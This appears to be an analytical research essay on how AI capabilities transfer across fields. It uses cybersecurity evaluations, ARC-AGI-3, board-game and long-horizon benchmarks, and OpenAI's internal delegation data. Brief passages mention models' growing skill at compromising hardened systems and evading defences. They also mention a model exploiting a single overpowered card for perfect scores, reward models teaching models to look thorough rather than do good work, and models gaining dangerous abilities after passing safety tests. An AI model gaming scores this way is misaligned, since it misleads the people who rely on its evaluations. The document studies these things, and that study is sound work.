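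| Evading defences, short tasks | 51% | 52% |

Astra became much better at finding and exploiting flaws but barely improved at evasion, which has less in common with programming. Transfer from software training would produce this pattern. So would a decision by OpenAI to train for finding flaws, which customers will pay for, and not for evasion, which mainly helps attackers.

Mythos Preview is still a plausible case of substantial transfer. Anthropic had little obvious reason to invent the claim, and the model's strength in long attacks is consistent with it. But the transfer would be from writing and repairing software to attacking it, and pre-training would have supplied much of the background knowledge. That would matter for security without making similar gains likely in work that is further from code or harder to check.

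Hacking requires some skills beyond checking and persistence. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 could sustain vulnerability research on widely used software for several days, but it could not produce a complete exploit against well-protected programs. OpenAI said the main bottleneck was judging which leads deserved more work. By September, according to OpenAI, Astra had compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the two organisations may have used different targets or standards. If OpenAI's account is right, Astra overcame much of that bottleneck in less than five months, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model to choose between leads.

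## Unfamiliar games and learning from experience

A model that looks for security flaws can draw on its practice in programming and on what people have written about security. The ARC-AGI tests leave as little room as possible for such preparation. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first test, and the organisation ARC Prize now runs the series.

The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few worked examples in which a rule turns one grid into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, remembering old answers helps little. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve every puzzle in the second version without training.

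ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple video games instead. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games for practice and keeps others hidden. ARC Prize (2026) says the hidden games prevent a model from succeeding through memorisation.

### A game without instructions

In the game labelled s5i5, coloured mechanisms on the screen grow, shrink and rotate. A person sees the screen as a picture, while a model gets it as text, along with the current level number. Clicking at (59, 11) lengthens the mechanism in colour 14, clicking at (39, 4) shortens the one in colour 9, and another control rotates part of the machine. Players can learn this only by clicking and watching what changes. They must also guess which arrangement completes the level, and the only confirmation is that the next level appears.

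ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples of the notes the model kept while playing. By level 8, the notes included a list of controls and their positions, the length of each mechanism, and a shorthand for plans. One plan was to extend the colour-8 mechanism to 3, retract colour 10 to 2, and then shorten colour 8 to 1. Since the plan lengthens a mechanism only to shorten it again, Astra was evidently planning several moves ahead.

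Another game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a special version of the test that let Astra run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Although people can solve all of the games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

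### Scores from March to December 2026

The best model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the games. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports further gains by early December, including a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

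| Model | Date of result | Standard harness, % | Developer's memory features, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2 | not given |

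TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

### What the harness contributes

In the spring, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It attributed their scores of under 1% to repeated reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI later examined GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and attributed much of the model's poor performance to the harness.

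OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

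The effect on Astra was similar, and ARC Prize measured it at six levels of reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. On the standard harness, "none" also beat "low", which scored 17.5%. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps.

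Other companies' models may benefit from better memory too. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with its product. If the result holds on hidden games, a model from July already had nearly all the ability the test measures, and the standard harness hid most of it. But the company was testing its own product, and anyone can tune software to the public games.

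ARC Prize says the standard harness lets it compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that its models learn and work with their reasoning retained. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The higher scores seem more relevant to transfer. The people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking, and OpenAI's memory features let a model use what it has discovered without giving it any information about the rules. The harness also cannot explain the whole rise, because Astra far outscored Sol with either kind of memory, although Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from hidden ones.

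### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping a test's games hidden prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games they build themselves. ARC Prize has evidence that models were trained on its earlier puzzles or similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models assigned the correct colours to grids when nothing in the task had mentioned colours. Models receive these grids as numbers, so a model that matches the numbers to the right colours almost certainly had ARC puzzles in its training data. This may not have been deliberate, because the puzzles had been on the internet for years and could have entered the pre-training data by accident.

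Direct training on such puzzles can be very effective. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, with two attempts at each. A high score on that version therefore requires neither broad knowledge nor general reasoning ability. The model did much worse on the harder second version, solving about 17% of the puzzles.

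Specialised systems now do well even on the second version. The best private score in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%. In the competition for ARC-AGI-3, the winning team scored 72.56% on games it had not seen. Competitors build their systems for these tests, so their success is weak evidence about transfer in general-purpose models. But it does show that developers can prepare a system for unfamiliar games by building it for that type of game.

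OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra trained on games with hidden rules. It had time to build some in the six months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's results. The experiments on small open models also give some reason to suspect direct training, because practice in mathematics and code hardly improved those models' scores on ARC puzzles. But Astra is far larger, and long-term planning and careful record-keeping help in the interactive games. Astra could have practised both in software work.

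Scores in other games rose at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's reports, gives results for the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. By October, frontier models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas months earlier they could barely win. Many people have written about Slay the Spire, so it is less useful than an obscure game for measuring transfer.

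If Astra did train on many games with hidden rules, the distinction between transfer and direct training becomes less sharp. Practice at discovering rules could help with any task whose rules the model doesn't know, at least if the task resembles the games, whereas practice at booking flights mainly teaches a model to book flights. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games are small and predictable, with definite goals. Work outside a game often has none of these properties. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require models to invent ideas and not just apply known ones.

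### Repeated play of an obscure board game

A model that could learn a new job while doing it would need no training for that job beforehand. Developers would not have to copy every company's programs or build an environment for every profession. They cannot get some of the necessary knowledge anyway, such as how one company's internal tools work. However, such a model could pass its safety tests before release and acquire a dangerous ability afterwards.

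Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure this kind of learning. Models repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. It has few players, consists almost entirely of cards, and takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Epoch AI gives the model the rulebook, a map and a way to look up cards, and encourages it to take notes. The score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21.

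Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the board game up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

The models were bad at managing fatigue, a basic part of the game that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play for about 15 rounds a day, while a player making random moves takes 3.5 and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight rounds. They also seldom tried different decks, even though a player can achieve perhaps twice as much with the strongest deck as with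 the weakest.

To test whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With it, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, and that developers could probably improve the scores by training on similar games.

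### Signs of learning by October

The July result did not last. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Some of this comes from learning during the test, which Epoch AI measures as follows:

learning score = best of two scored playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two scored playthroughs without practice

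Taking the better of two playthroughs rewards luck, but it does so in both of the scores that are subtracted to measure learning. At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained between two and three.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a card that avoids much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited its full power. Epoch AI banned it in September to measure broader skill. Finding such a card is a real discovery, and the best human player relied on it too, but a model can make one discovery without getting better at the rest of the game. Epoch AI does not specify whether Opus 5.5's gain came from the version of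 the test that allowed the card. If it did, the card could account for much of the improvement.

Memory also affects these scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it summarised its history after 250,000 tokens than when it waited much longer, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary. These differences amount to two to three objectives, about as much as most models gain from practice. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, complained that the setup may prevent models from showing how well they can learn. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI declined to force agents to tidy their notes because it considers tidying them part of the skill.

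### Improvement over runs of up to 72 hours

A week after Epoch AI's first report, researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, published much more optimistic results. *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how agents improve on 134 tasks, including scientific modelling, software, formal proofs, professional documents and a few games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time, and it can submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score or comments.

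Five models attempted each task three times. Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. The researchers call the curve a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. For a hypothetical agent with a ceiling of 60 points, a t_mid of two hours and a β of 1, the score would be 30 after two hours, 45 after six, 51 after 12 and 58 after 72, so most of the improvement comes early.

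The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. Progress is slow at first because the agent has few achievements to build on. It speeds up as these accumulate, and slows again when few are left to reach.

The curve fits the 12-hour averages almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. A close fit is not very surprising, because an average of best scores can only rise and is bound to be fairly smooth over 134 tasks. Several other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well. Better evidence comes from forecasting, where curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. The 72-hour results are more limited, covering only 18 tasks and two models.

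*EdgeBench* also reports that the speed at which agents learn has doubled roughly every three months among frontier models released since September 2025. That period of about ten months covers only about three doublings, so a few unusual models could change the estimated rate considerably.

### Why the two findings differ

Both teams tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that summer, so the models don't explain why their results differ. But the teams measured different things. *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, which can rise even if an agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent scores 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 at random in each game. Its average score would stay at 8, but its best score so far would average 8 after one game, 8.8 after two and 9.9 after ten. Epoch AI would find no learning, while a chart of best scores would show steady improvement.

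The ByteDance researchers compared one long run with several independent fresh starts. The long run did better, so luck does not fully explain the results, and agents were getting something from their earlier work. But much of what they kept was the work itself, such as a half-written program, which an agent can usefully build on without becoming a better programmer. An Earthborne Rangers player, by contrast, starts again and keeps only its notes.

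The feedback also differed. *EdgeBench* agents received a judge's feedback on the quality of their submissions, and many tasks involved software or mathematics, where models had plenty of practice at responding to test results. Players of Earthborne Rangers had to discover the objectives and work out which of hundreds of decisions had made them lose. Models may have learned to use clear feedback on familiar work before they learned to draw lessons from experience in an unfamiliar game.

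A third benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), falls somewhere between the two. It tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark covers 301 tasks in six sequences and shows that the leading systems improve with experience on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first, with a reward of 0.196, when it only keeps earlier tasks in its context. It does slightly worse inside Claude Code, a much more elaborate scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.183. These differences are small, but they give no sign that a more capable model or a better scaffold automatically leads to more learning from experience.

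The ability to learn on the job could itself come from direct training. Developers can reward a model for keeping useful notes over many attempts, just as they reward correct answers. The improvement on EBR-bench between July and October could have come from such training or from better reasoning in general. For a company with an unusual job to fill, the source of this ability matters less than whether it extends to that job. The models that gained two to five objectives had eight full playthroughs in which mistakes had no consequences, and few workplaces can offer a new employee similar practice.

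## AI research work and tasks that need judgement

Most research combines choices about what to study with work that is easier to check, such as writing the code for an experiment. A researcher may wait months for the result of such a choice, and never learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. Because AI research involves both kinds of work, they can be compared within one profession. METR and OpenAI both published evidence on this comparison in November 2026.

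### Evaluations and arguments that people had to judge

Kinniment and colleagues' November measurements included tasks that no program can grade well. In one, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, models had to design new evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs.

Suppose a model proposes to plant a bug in training code to test whether an agent can debug it. If the error message gives the line number of the bug, the agent only has to read it, and the test measures very little. The bug might also be so obscure that every agent fails, or the scoring program might reject good repairs. A computer can confirm that the test runs, but judging whether its scores would be meaningful takes an experienced person.

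METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design might be sound enough to discuss but not one a researcher would want to build. A count of useful designs can't show improvement below that level, because it stays at zero until the first success. The ratings can, but they have no unit, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

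In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This November task probably drew on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so human ratings have to serve as one. If two experts give an argument 40 and 70 out of 100, a model that gives it 55 is not clearly wrong. Even an excellent judge would disagree with some of the ratings, so a model's score means little unless it is compared with a human score.

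This task requires less than designing an evaluation does, because the model only has to recognise a good argument. If models fall short even at this, their trouble with research probably goes beyond a shortage of ideas, and they may also be worse than people at telling which of their ideas are good.

Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development, citing early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

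Models do much better at research with a numerical goal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but it shows how much a better model can help when someone else has already decided what to improve and the improvement can be timed.

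### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published success rates for requests that its own researchers made to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

To calculate such a rate, OpenAI has to estimate how long a person would have needed for each request and whether the agent succeeded. METR can pay someone to do the same task and then run a scoring program, but a company can't sensibly have its researchers repeat thousands of delegated jobs by hand, and many requests have no automatic test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a success as a task completed without human intervention. It adds that work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. If some of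 these mistakes are found only later, the success rates are too high.

They are also averages over very different kinds of work. The table below combines the rates from TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

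| Kind of work | Estimated success, % |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25 |

Agents did worst at work on serving code, even though a program can test whether the code is fast and gives the right output. They did well at answering technical questions, where the answers are harder to check automatically. The results therefore don't divide simply into checkable work and work that needs judgement. Length probably explains part of this, since answering a question usually takes much less time than changing a large serving system. The standard of success may differ too, because colleagues can accept a slightly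 clumsy message but not code that occasionally crashes.

Of these tasks, building environments (29%) is the most similar to METR's test of evaluation design. Both require the agent to invent a task and a way of scoring it, and a task that runs without errors can still be worthless.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learn which jobs agents do well and send more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. At the rates in the table, moving ten of every 100 jobs from serving code to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 points. But producing the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks this way would mean moving 43 of every 100 jobs from the worst category to the best. A shift that large seems unlikely, so the agents themselves have probably improved. Researchers may also have begun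 to delegate harder jobs as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents succeeded on about a third of tasks that take half a day to a day. Extending the October figures to a three-day task gives a success rate of roughly 17%. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because it doesn't specify how often the system succeeds and it allows a person to direct the work. But it is much weaker than the same claim about a human intern, whom an employer would expect to finish most assignments.

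People at OpenAI still supply nearly all the main ideas. Infobae reports that researchers in pre-training credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said one idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

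The researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas and results deserve more work, but they still value them highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Another poll asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These answers suggest that agents can be very valuable to people who have research taste themselves, but they concern hypothetical choices and come from employees of the company that makes the agents.

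### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. His 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI (raised to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. They come from data that the two companies published about their own use of AI, Google's with the release of Gemini 4 Argon.

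His benchmark figures are not direct measurements. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, about five more points on this index go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

A model ten points ahead of another would therefore have a horizon four times as long. Estimates made this way are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the length Naam finds there, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the length he finds there. He adds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

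The nine-hour figure for OpenAI is plausible as a benchmark figure. On METR's second suite, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. So the large gap does not come from an exaggerated extrapolation.

Naam thinks this is because benchmark developers need results a program can score, and so leave out the messiness of real work. In a passage Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

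The argument relies on figures from two companies. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whose time the comparison uses

Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR bases its time horizons on how long skilled people new to a project take. An estimate of how long an OpenAI researcher would take is presumably for someone who knows the code and has done similar work. When METR gave outside contractors problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

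Dividing Naam's gaps by METR's range of five to 18 leaves gaps of two to seven times for OpenAI and two to eight times for Google. Naam also expects some difference in timing, and says earlier estimates put it at up to ten times, which would leave gaps of about three and four times. Differences in timing could therefore account for most of the gap, but METR's range comes from a small number of problems, and neither company's time estimates have been compared with those of METR's contractors.

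METR's times are also uncertain, because METR estimated them for most tasks of eight hours or more, and Naam's benchmark figure for OpenAI falls just inside that range. If those estimates were twice the true times, correcting them could halve the gap.

Which timing is better depends on the question. A company deciding whether an agent can replace an hour of its best researcher's time needs the expert's timing, which makes the agents look weaker. But the contractor's timing is a fairer measure of an agent's skill, because an agent usually starts a job knowing as little about the project as a new contractor does. Much of what Naam measures may be a lack of knowledge about the company's code and plans, and a better model would not necessarily have that knowledge either.

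### Requests that nobody could complete

Some of the requests in OpenAI's data are probably ambiguous or impossible. Even a small share of these has a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose that a share a of requests fails whatever the agent does, and that the rest follow METR's usual curve. The overall success rate on tasks of length t is then

p = (1 − a) × σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where h is the agent's 50% horizon on reasonable requests, β is the slope and σ is the logistic function that METR uses. With a horizon of two hours on reasonable requests and a slope of 0.6, an outsider would measure these horizons:

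| Share of requests that must fail | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24 |
| 10% | 93 | 11 |
| 15% | 79 | 5 |
| 20% | 67 | none |

In the last row, the agent never quite reaches 80% success, however short the task. The 50% horizon also falls, but much less. A very short 80% horizon can therefore mean that the agent is unreliable, or that a tenth of the requests it receives make no sense.

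Naam's adjustment should remove this effect, and he says its uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. But it is hard to know how many requests were truly impossible. An agent that misunderstands a vague request has failed in one sense, because a good colleague might have asked what the researcher meant. Asking is part of judgement, so correcting for every ambiguous request would remove some of the failures that make real work harder than a benchmark.

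### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap stayed at 33 times and growth continued at METR's latest rate, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October.

Something similar appears in the two pairs of success rates OpenAI published for March and October. Fitting a curve to each month's pair gives these horizons:

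| Success rate | March, minutes | October, minutes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 133 | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 | 16 | 1.3 times |

METR's trend implies growth of about 3.9 times over those seven months. The 50% horizon fell somewhat short of that, and the 80% horizon fell far short. The two differ because the October curve is flatter. Agents had become much better at long tasks, but the curve implies that they still often failed at short ones.

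The 80% figures are extrapolations, since tasks of two to eight hours provide little information about tasks of 15 minutes. If the curve instead has METR's usual slope in both months, the horizon grows about as fast as METR's trend at every success rate. Naam used more detailed data, so his result does not depend on this extrapolation. Still, with both methods, the answer depends heavily on how reliable the work has to be.

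Agents may have improved little at short jobs, or a change in what researchers delegate could have produced the same result. The researchers' agents did about 11 times as much work in October as in May, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents at once. Someone supervising four agents has less time to write careful instructions for each. In the example above, a rise in impossible requests from 10% to 15% cuts the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a seventh. A modest decline in the quality of requests could therefore offset several months of real progress measured at the 80% level.

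OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November posts. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't confirm the trend.

METR's choice of tasks is another reason to expect a widening gap. METR explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Because METR selects them this way, progress on these tasks is likely to be rapid. A company's daily work includes tasks that may stay out of reach for much longer. METR's trend might therefore be faster than the trend in ordinary work, even if every measurement is correct.

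Naam's figures are only weak evidence that models lack judgement, because even a fully checkable job would count towards his gap if an expert could do it quickly, the request was confusing or a tool failed.

### Why judgement lags

Newsroom America reports the explanation that reinforcement learning is difficult where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Suppose a developer wanted to reward good evaluation designs, using eight attempts at each of 1,000 design problems. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each attempt, the judging would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, whereas a program can check 8,000 answers to mathematics problems in minutes. Choosing a research direction is even harder to train, because an expert can only guess whether the direction will succeed, and finding out may require months of experiments.

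The lack of a quick check is also a problem during the work itself, because the agent may spend days improving an experiment that was never worth running.

Epoch AI cautions, for similar reasons, that the faster progress it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

In *AI Takeoff*, a post on how AI research might speed up, ronbodkin (2026) distinguishes two kinds of research taste. The first is the ability to predict which improvements in small experiments will carry over to a full-sized model. Developers learn the answer whenever they train a large model, so they can use the results to train an AI to predict better. The second is the ability to judge whether the score an experiment improves is related to what people want from the model. This is much harder to learn from feedback, because the score can rise while the model becomes no more useful. METR's evaluation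 task mostly requires the second kind.

ronbodkin assumes that AI improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast as at the first. In his model, assuming equal speeds instead brings forward the date when AI outperforms the top experts by 20 months. The one-sixth is a guess and not a measurement, but the result shows how much can depend on it.

A second explanation is that developers have done less to train models for judgement. Such training is possible even when checking the work takes a lot of effort. Yin and colleagues made a small model much better at conversation by using a reward model that had learned from human preferences, and developers could use a dataset of rated philosophical arguments to do the same for philosophy. OpenAI may also have a growing record of which pieces of agents' work its researchers accepted, corrected or rejected. It does not disclose whether it trains on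 such records. If it does, the agents' judgement could improve as researchers use them and find their mistakes.

This approach risks teaching a model to score well rather than to do good work. A reward model trained on too few good evaluation designs might give high scores to designs that only look thorough, and the trained model would then produce more of them. OpenAI's researchers already describe some of their agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review.

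Taste may also carry over poorly from one field to another. An experienced machine-learning researcher knows which methods have failed before and which results tend to disappear in larger models, but that knowledge would not help much in judging an argument about ethics. Much of it is missing from pre-training data, since researchers rarely publish their failed experiments. In the small open models, practice on mathematics helped least with questions that depend on specialist knowledge, which suggests something similar. But those questions were factual, and judging an idea takes more than knowing facts.

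Of these explanations, the lack of an easy way to check the work has the most support, partly because it also explains why developers have trained less for judgement. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents do fairly well at communication and technical questions, which programs can't easily grade either. Pre-training data contains vast numbers of explanations and messages to imitate, but far fewer records of a researcher choosing between several possible experiments and learning which choice was right.

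An experiment could help distinguish weak transfer from a lack of direct training. A developer could train a model on rated philosophical arguments, then have METR's staff score its evaluation designs alongside those of the same model without that training. If the model's philosophical scores rose but its designs did not improve, developers would probably have to train judgement one field at a time. If the designs improved too, a modest number of expert ratings in a few fields might be enough to improve judgement in many others.

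## Whether ability rises together across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Anyone can check this from published scores, without knowing how a developer trained its models. We would expect this pattern if practice in one field improved a model in many others. But several things besides transfer also make scores rise together, so the pattern alone does not prove it.

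### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

A table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark can hold thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) can summarise the table in fewer numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

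Here is a hypothetical table with four models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Office tasks | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 | +5 |

Scores vary equally on both benchmarks, so the two components are the last two columns (up to a change of scale). The averages are 30, 10, 10 and 30 points from their mean of 50, and the squares of these distances add to 2,000. The half-differences are all 5 points from zero, and their squares add to 100. The first component therefore accounts for 2,000/2,100, or 95%, of the variance, so one number per model describes the table almost completely. The correlation between the benchmarks is 0.90.

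The first component's share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how closely they agree. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With two benchmarks, a share of 50% means no correlation at all. With 30, it means a correlation of about 0.5 between every pair.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single dimension from the start. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

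expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR's time horizon works in much the same way, except that METR takes difficulty from the time people need, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' own scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

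Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The evidence that models have a single underlying ability is that one capability number per model predicts most of that model's individual scores well. The number's existence is not evidence, because the formula gives each model one number whether or not such an ability exists.

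Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. These can't show whether the fields developers train for most have improved fastest, because Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### One large component and a smaller one

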